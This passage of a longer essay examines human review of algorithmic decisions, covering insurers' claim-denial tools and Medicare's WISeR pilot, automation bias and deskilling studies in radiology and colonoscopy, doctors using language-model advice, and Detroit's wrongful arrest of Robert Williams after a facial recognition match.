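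The company's statement could be true even if the report about the target is correct. A case manager might have 50 patients, each with a projected stay of 20 days, for a total of 1,000 days. If the target applies to that total, she has ten days to spare. She can give one slow-healing patient ten extra days, or ten patients one day each. After that, she has to shorten another patient's stay to offset each extra day. No rule requires her to follow the estimate for a particular patient, and she may depart from it in any single case, but not in many. If the target applies to each patient separately, she has less than five hours to spare on a 20-day stay.

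Such a target also hides the tool's mistakes. Nobody can predict an old person's recovery from a broken leg to within a few hours, so real stays should often differ from the estimate. If staff keep stays close to the estimate, the tool will look remarkably accurate to the company. Later versions, if trained on those stays, may repeat its mistakes.

A high volume of claims can have a similar effect without any threat of discipline. A Cigna director who opened every file would clear far fewer claims than her colleagues, and the monthly scorecard would show it. She and the case manager would both formally have the authority to change the outcome, as the ICO's draft criteria require, but the director doesn't have time to learn about the patient and, if the allegations are right, the case manager has no control over the result. A doctor who signs thousands of letters a day can still be blamed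 for signing decisions on files she knows she has not read, but the managers who set the target or designed the batches deserve more of the blame.

### What the appeal figures show

According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, patients appealed only about 0.2% of the denials, and about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. The 90% covers only appealed denials, so it is not an error rate for nH Predict, although many people have since quoted it as one. Out of 100,000 denials, these figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. They do not show whether the other 99,800 denials were correct, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial because it has received new medical records, and such a reversal does not prove that the tool's estimate was wrong.

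The US health department's inspector general published better figures in June 2026 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). They cover requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care professionals, 19 companies with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members denied 12% of these requests.

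| | Complaint against UnitedHealth | Inspector general's review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of denials appealed | 0.2% | 18% |
| Share of appealed denials reversed | 90% | 95% |
| Share of all denials reversed on appeal | 0.18% | 17% |

The 17% in the last row is much more useful than the 95% above it. Insurers reversed about one in six of their denials, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have been upheld on appeal. According to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general concluded that insurers had refused some members necessary care, and expressed concern about the denials that nobody appealed.

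NaviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% at other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials, according to the American Hospital Association. These figures fit the patients' case but do not prove it, because they concern admission, while nH Predict estimates the length of a stay, and because naviHealth may have dealt with different kinds of patients.

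### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

In February 2025 the judge allowed part of the suit against UnitedHealth to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The surviving claims resemble those against Cigna. They depend on a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

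In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The court refused the patients' request for documents on naviHealth's incentives for employees to use the tool, as National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports. That refusal could make the case harder to prove. Design documents may show what the company intended, but even a tool designed as a guide can determine decisions if staff are penalized for departing from it.

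The case has not reached a decision on the facts. In July 2026 the patients' lawyers asked to replace another plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against repaying part of the premiums (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

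### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California already required a licensed professional to make these denials while Cigna was using PxDx. A newer state law, SB 1120, has also regulated insurers' software since January 2025. The software may not itself deny care as medically unnecessary or rely only on data about groups of patients. A licensed professional must decide based on the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so calling PxDx simple matching software would not exempt Cigna.

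SB 1120 would clearly prohibit a system that sends out denials with no doctor involved. What it adds is less clear when a doctor signs every denial, because the law sets no minimum time per case and no limit on targets. A regulator would still have to show that the doctor signed without deciding the case, as Cigna's patients are trying to do under the older law. State laws also cover only part of the market, because federal law largely exempts employers that fund their own health plans from state insurance rules, and it governs Medicare Advantage plans like Lokken's.

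Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The rule addresses the main complaint about nH Predict, because an estimate drawn from similar patients is not enough to end someone's care. But a reviewer who follows the estimate can still cite facts from the patient's file, just as a judge who follows a risk score can cite the defendant's record. The rule had been in force for five months when insurers made the denials that the inspector general studied, so it evidently did not prevent many denials that were later overturned on appeal. It does help patients in one way, because Medicare holds plans responsible for their contractors' compliance, as LeadingAge, a trade association for providers of care to older people, points out. An insurer therefore cannot simply blame naviHealth.

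Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing number of state laws that press insurers to show that AI complements human judgment in these reviews. Arizona, for example, now requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgment. This bars directors from signing denials in batches, but it may not stop them from clicking through denials one at a time unless regulators check how long each review took. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who rubber-stamped software output would struggle to meet the state's existing requirement to be objective and flexible, which suggests that enforcement matters more than new wording.

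A minimum review time per case would be easy to enforce, but it would waste time on simple claims, and a doctor could wait out the minimum without reading the case. Regulators would learn more from the number of cases per reviewer, reviewers' targets and the results of a second review. Independent doctors could estimate how often the insurer was wrong by re-examining a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, since patients who appeal are unusual.

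### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The federal government now runs a similar arrangement. Traditional Medicare, which the government administers directly, has rarely required prior authorisation (approval before treatment). Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in six states for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies handle the requests with the help of AI, but a licensed clinician must make every decision not to pay. A mistake can do more harm here than under PxDx because the patient may go without the treatment.

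One of the companies, Cohere Health, says that its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports this alongside an estimate that only 62% of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. Both can be true, because software that approves some requests and passes the rest to a clinician never denies care itself, but it does decide which patients face a possible denial. The clinician can protect those patients only if she has time to read their records. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that clinicians with heavy workloads will resist the AI's advice. Studies of doctors reading scans test how well clinicians resist wrong advice when they look at the case.

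The pilot also gives the companies a reason to keep denials high. As Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, their pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, though they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That penalty is weaker when fewer patients appeal. If patients appealed 18% of denials, as in the nursing-home figures, a company whose every denial was wrong would still be paid for 82% of them, unless Medicare or the patients' doctors found the errors another way.

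Medicare, which runs the programme, does check the companies. Between January and March 2026 it sent warning letters to four of the six about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes much of the programme, sued for records. EFF's account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), describes widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients.

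Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15% from their earlier level, and the other services on the list by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Medicare could begin to find out by having other doctors review a random sample of the refused requests, with the full medical records but without the AI's recommendation.

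## Doctors reading scans with AI

A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, has the image in front of her and years of training in what to look for. She is therefore much better placed to notice an AI system's mistakes than a medical reviewer at an insurer, who may never open the patient's file. To test whether doctors do notice, some researchers have deliberately given them wrong advice. Others have followed doctors who use AI at work.

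### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after a breast scan. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

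| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than their colleagues did, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. But they still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, which in a clinic could send a healthy woman for more tests.

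Someone who copied every suggestion in the main part of the experiment would have rated 28 of the 40 mammograms correctly. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would have got about 25 right, and a very experienced one 28 or 29. The two less experienced groups did worse on average than the advice they were checking, because they rejected some good suggestions and followed some bad ones.

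These figures do not carry over directly to clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not to a working tool. The researchers also set the share of wrong suggestions at 30%, which is high. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the twelve may simply have been hard to classify.

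*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The three inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the three very experienced ones. Expertise seems to have protected the very experienced readers completely, although three people are too few to rely on.

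In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples and estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of each. After seeing an AI's estimate, they switched to its side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate cannot be compared with the higher figures for mammograms, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anybody.

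*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which a lung pathology model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Under a strict definition, harm from adopting a wrong prediction occurred in 12 observations, which is 0.2% of the total but a tenth of the number of wrong predictions. Patients were safer in this trial largely because the model made few errors for the pathologists to adopt.

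### Why good predictions may not help

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history improved their assessments, but on average the predictions did not. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, also finds evidence of "automation neglect", which means giving an AI's prediction less weight than it deserves.

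Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%, and the AI also gives 60%. If the two opinions were independent and the chance of pneumonia before the scan was 50%, together they would justify an estimate of about 69%. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow, its agreement adds almost nothing and she should stay close to 60%. A radiologist who makes both mistakes gets too little from the AI when it has detected something she missed, and may become too confident when it has not.

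Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless doctors can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using AI. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 scans, and the AI's confidence is high for 700 of them.

| | Scans the AI gets right | Scans the doctor gets right |
|---|---|---|
| AI is sure (700 scans) | 686 | 644 |
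| AI is unsure (300 scans) | 210 | 255 |
| All scans | 896 | 899 |

Neither the AI nor the doctor is clearly better overall. If the AI handles the 700 scans and the doctor the other 300, together they get 941 right and cut errors by about two-fifths. A doctor who saw the AI's answer for every scan could match this only if she nearly always followed it when the AI's confidence was high and ignored it when its confidence was low. The radiologists in the experiment did not weigh the predictions nearly that well.

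The division also makes responsibility clearer. The doctor is responsible for the 300 scans she read. No doctor judged the other 700, so the hospital is responsible for choosing the AI and for setting the level of confidence required to use its reading without a doctor's. Many patients would object to this arrangement, and it works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which the hospital would have to keep checking.

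### The Swedish screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more cautious division of work. Swedish women aged 40 to 74 are regularly invited to breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to the usual double reading.

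| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms.

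Cancers that appear between screenings, known as interval cancers, took longer to count because the researchers had to follow the women for two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and they include those the radiologists missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises that there were 12% fewer of them with AI. But the difference could easily be due to chance, since the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that the new method was not more than 20% worse.

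In the final results, sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was also higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. This difference is less likely to be due to chance. But not every extra cancer found was necessarily worth finding. Over the two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the 65 additional women probably benefited from an early diagnosis of a cancer that double reading would have missed. Others may have been treated unnecessarily for a tumour that grew too slowly ever to harm them. The trial cannot show how many women fall into each group, because its main outcome was the number of interval cancers.

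MASAI avoids a weakness of the recruitment tools that the ICO examined, where managers hardly looked at candidates with low ratings. A woman with a low score loses the second reading, but a radiologist still reads her mammogram. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the older of two versions of a model gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, detecting any cancer with a lower score would depend on one radiologist.

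The trial cannot separate the effect of the marks on the images from the effect of sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers. It also did not test the software alone, since it compared one or two radiologists using AI with two working without it. But it does show that doctors in an ordinary screening programme can do better work with AI, with far fewer readings.

### How doctors change as they use AI

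A trial of a new tool may not show how doctors will use it once it is familiar. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year only 12%.

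As with the loan officers, agreement alone cannot show whether the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right or were checking it less carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which gave them a reason to check less, but patients did not die more often. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted nearly all of them, so the final diagnosis still depended partly on who read the scan.

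Doctors who depend on AI might also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies this in colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video, and their doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

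Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. If the software caused this drop, a few months of use reduced very experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth.

The study was observational, so it is far from certain that AI caused the drop in detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients before and after AI was introduced may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients were examined without AI. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised detection slightly rather than lowered it. However, the study did not report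 how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors who hurry find less. It also found no significant fall in the average number of adenomas per examination, and no fall in advanced ones. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

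| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did no more than 25 examinations after losing the AI. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Their data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, but not with one as large as the 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma in the Polish study. However, the two studies measured different things.

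The Norwegian study has the better design because it followed the same doctors through all three stages, but neither study covers years of daily use or doctors who trained with AI from the start. Any loss of skill may not matter much while the software is running. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. The loss matters more when the doctor is checking the software, because she must recognise growths it has not highlighted. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse at unaided work, some earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skills had already declined.

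### Advice from language models

Unlike scan-reading software, large language models can discuss a whole case and argue for a diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests their use for second opinions, summarises several randomised trials. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. Another trial by Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care but made them slower. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors using AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone in either of the two later trials.

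An average gain can hide harm in the cases where the model is wrong, as it did for the students in Skitka's flight simulator. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based study that drew on dermatological expertise, found that doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the models when they should not have.

A wrong answer from a language model might be harder for doctors to reject than a wrong category next to a mammogram, because it comes with fluent reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Testing it would require giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis with and without the persuasive text.

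### When the combination beats both

These medical results fit the wider pattern in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review that Wilson and colleagues cite. The review combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

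The experiments used different tasks and scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by an average of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by an average of 0.23. In the typical experiment, an organisation would have made fewer mistakes by finding out which of the two was better and using only that one.

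The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, adding the AI produced better results than either achieved alone, with a *g* of 0.46. The combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the better performer. A group of experiments in the review shows this contrast across different tasks using the same set-up.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
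|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI had made a mistake. They did not test this interpretation, but it would also explain why the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions.

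The losses where the AI was better support Green's objection to asking staff to check a system that their employer adopted because it outperforms them. But for a hospital that must have a doctor decide, the relevant comparison is still with people alone, and by that measure AI usually helps.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models, and found the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.53, but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The comparison with AI alone rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results.

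In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which adds some support for designs like MASAI's. The 2024 review included only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. The newer result is a correlation, so other differences between teams that divide the work and teams that don't may explain it.

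### Changing what the doctor sees

Hospitals that use both a doctor and an AI on a case can try to change how the doctor receives the AI's advice. One option, which Green calls promising, is to require the doctor to record her own judgment before she sees the AI's answer. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring, and recording her judgment first keeps the doctor from anchoring on the AI's answer.

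The benefit of making an estimate before seeing the AI's output is uncertain. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had done so, and the AI still misled them more often than it corrected them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they changed their first reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. About as many said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they kept the same category but became more confident in it, trust in the AI was the main reason.

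Recording the doctor's first judgment also lets a hospital count how often the AI corrects its doctors and how often it misleads them, once the true diagnosis is known. Without that record, the hospital can't tell a doctor who agreed with the AI all along from one who gave up a correct diagnosis. Recording takes extra time, since the doctor has to assess every case before the AI can help her.

Explaining the AI's output is a more popular remedy, and the evidence on it conflicts. Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more with AI when it explained its output. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made doctors less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the advice did not solve the problem.

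*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a possible reason for the disagreement. It reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 review and separates experiments that told participants whether their answers were right from those that did not. Explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone when participants got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. People may need to see many explanations alongside the correct answers to learn which explanations are good. The researchers call the evidence tentative because few of the original experiments gave feedback.

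Screening gives radiologists little feedback of this kind. Radiologists who recall a woman for more tests can soon learn the result, but if they wrongly clear a mammogram, the cancer may not appear for two years, and they find out only if someone tells them. They therefore learn much less about the errors that do the most harm. A hospital could let its doctors practise with the AI's explanations on old scans whose outcomes are known.

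Dratsch suggests showing how confident the AI is in each answer, according to RSNA, but displaying confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 review either. In principle, it should help a doctor concentrate on the cases where the AI is unsure. But she still has to decide how much weight to give "90% certain" against her own view, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study were bad at this. Using the AI's confidence to decide which doctor reads a scan, or how many do, spares her that decision.

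Another proposal is to slow people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers to add "strategic points of friction" that interrupt quick approval and prompt people to think. They draw on research into attention and automation but do not test the idea. Time seems to matter, because in *Stuck on Suggestions* experts who followed wrong advice made larger errors under time pressure, though they did not follow it more often. A compulsory pause might not reduce those errors, since a doctor can wait ten seconds without looking at the scan again, and the word "Verify" on the screen did not help Skitka's students. A hospital could test a pause by mixing wrong suggestions into a set of old scans, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and counting how many its doctors catch with and without it.

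## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

A detective can have months to check a facial recognition match, while a doctor reading a scan may have only minutes to notice an AI system's error. The detective can also look for evidence that the software never had. Even so, in January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after software matched a blurred image of the thief to his photo. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false match. Several people had approved steps towards the arrest, so the case is a good test of who is accountable when people act on a wrong output.

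### From a blurred image to an arrest

The most detailed account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which Williams's lawyers filed in his lawsuit against the city. Some of what follows is allegation, because the complaint gives his side and the city later settled without admitting liability.

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He wore a baseball cap and never looked directly into the security camera. The Detroit police did nothing for five months. Then Detective Levan Adams picked a still from the video and asked for a facial recognition search, which the Michigan State Police ran. In the still, the thief's face was dark, turned away and partly hidden by the cap.

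Facial recognition software turns a face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of photos in a database. It cannot establish for certain that two photos show the same person, so it typically lists possible matches ranked by a confidence score. The State Police sent back a report that named only Williams and left out the confidence score and the other candidates. The software had matched the thief to an expired driving licence photo of Williams, but his current licence photo, also held by the state, had not come up as a likely match. A notice on the report said that the match was "an investigative lead only" and was not probable cause, the legal grounds that police need for an arrest.

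Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. A shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola told Bussa that it did not want to force its employees to appear in court. Bussa instead asked a security consultant who worked for Shinola to identify the thief, whom she had seen only on the video. On 30 July she compared photos of six men with a still from the video that she had brought along, and picked Williams. According to the complaint, another detective had already told her that facial recognition had produced a match, and Bussa stood a few feet away as she chose.

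Bussa wrote a request for an arrest warrant the same day. He cited a facial recognition "hit" and the consultant's identification, but did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. None of his supervisors was in the office, so he got approval from a sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience. The county prosecutor's office and a magistrate then approved the warrant without Bussa having sent either of them the video.

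Police arrested Williams on 9 January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When he held the still up next to his face, the officers questioning him realised he was not the thief. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

### Why the line-up added so little

A photo line-up normally tests whether a suspect matches an eyewitness's memory, but the consultant had no memory of the thief. She compared a poor image with a set of licence photos, as the software had already done, so her answer largely repeated the software's evidence.

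A real eyewitness's choice would have been better evidence, but still weaker than it seemed. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a line-up that follows a match "essentially" rigged, because it includes someone whom a computer picked for his resemblance to the thief. An innocent man whom the software finds will nearly always look like the thief, whereas one whom police find in some other way will do so only by coincidence.

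To see how much this matters, suppose that before the line-up there is a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that an eyewitness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

| How police found the suspect | Chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty once she has picked him |
|---|---|---|
| Through a car's number plate | 10% | 60% |
| Through facial recognition | 50% | 23% |

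The witness is equally good in both cases and may be equally confident, but after a facial recognition search her choice raises the chance of guilt by only three percentage points. A detective who treats her choice as independent confirmation makes the same mistake as the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

The people who approved the warrant also relied on the first match. They read that software and a witness had both identified Williams, which sounds like two pieces of evidence. They could have asked how the witness was able to recognize the thief, but nothing in the request indicated that she had not been present at the theft. Adding reviewers helps little if they see only what the previous person wrote.

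Police did have some evidence independent of the software. The request did not mention that Bussa thought the thief had probably stolen from other shops as well, or that the department had a number plate from those thefts that it could not link to Williams.

### How the police chief explained the arrest

Detroit's police chief, James Craig, apologised in June 2020 and blamed "shoddy investigative work", according to ClickOnDetroit's *‘Shoddy investigative work’* (2020). He said he was considering disciplining the investigators. The following month he told the city's Board of Police Commissioners that the work had been "sloppy".

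Vice (2020) reported that Craig also told a public meeting that police relying only on the software would fail to solve 95% to 97% of cases. In a passage preserved by the AI Incident Database, he then said that the technology by itself would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". This was an off-the-cuff estimate, not a measured error rate, and it confuses failing to solve a case with misidentifying someone. A search can fail to solve a case because it points to the wrong person or because it finds nobody, which harms no one.

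Craig used the estimate to explain why police must not rely on the software alone, which he said would break the department's policy. But if the chief believed the software was usually wrong, he had a strong reason to make sure detectives knew how to check a match. The department had no policy on facial recognition when Adams requested the search in March 2019. In April it adopted a procedure that required staff to assess the quality of the image and have a second examiner review any match. According to the complaint, the procedure applied only to the Crime Intelligence Unit, which handled the searches. Detectives outside the unit did not have to know about it, and nobody had to re-examine earlier matches. Bussa, also according to the complaint, had no training in how facial recognition works or in how to be a detective.

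In the ACLU's *The videotaped deposition of James Craig* (2023), Craig testified that he managed the department overall, including its training, and reviewed new policies before the Board approved them. He said he worked through an executive team and could not know about every investigation. The list of exhibits for his testimony includes an official reprimand for Adams and disciplinary notices for two other people, but does not give the reasons for them.

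The supplier, DataWorks Plus, could argue that the user chose a bad image. According to the complaint, it had warned Detroit when bidding for the contract that some images might be "unsearchable" unless the angle and lighting were corrected. But the warning does not address differences in accuracy between groups. The complaint cites government tests in which two algorithms from Rank One Computing, a developer that DataWorks recommends, misidentified Black people at far higher rates than white people. Those tests used good photos, so a detective cannot remove the difference by choosing a better still.

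### The settlement and "lead only" rules

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The rest of the settlement, which is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), changes how the police may use a match. The court can enforce those terms until June 2028.

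Police may now search only for suspects in violent crimes and the most serious home break-ins. They may not put a suspect in a photo line-up unless they have reliable evidence against him apart from the match. A match and a line-up together are never enough for an arrest, so police need further independent evidence, such as phone records or DNA. Several other rules correct particular faults in the Williams investigation:

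- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up.
- The officer who runs a photo line-up must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.
- The report on a match must describe any flaws in the image, and state how many other photos of the same person were in the database.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a match, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest or a warrant request that follows from it.

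The rule on other photos would have drawn attention to Williams's current licence photo, which the software had failed to match. The extra signatures seem less valuable, since his warrant already had several. They will help only if the people signing look at the independent evidence, which the new forms at least require detectives to list.

The older approach was to label a match as only a lead and leave the rest to the detective. In a letter about Maryland's policy, the ACLU of Maryland writes that such labels have long been standard, and that police had received this warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. The letter lists at least six lawsuits across the country. One of them, *Oliver v. Bussa*, names the same detective as Williams's case. Porcha Woodruff filed another. Her arrest led Detroit to change its rules on line-ups and facial recognition again, according to MIRS's *Detroit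 Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. After the Williams case, Craig had said that an earlier policy change would prevent more arrests like it.

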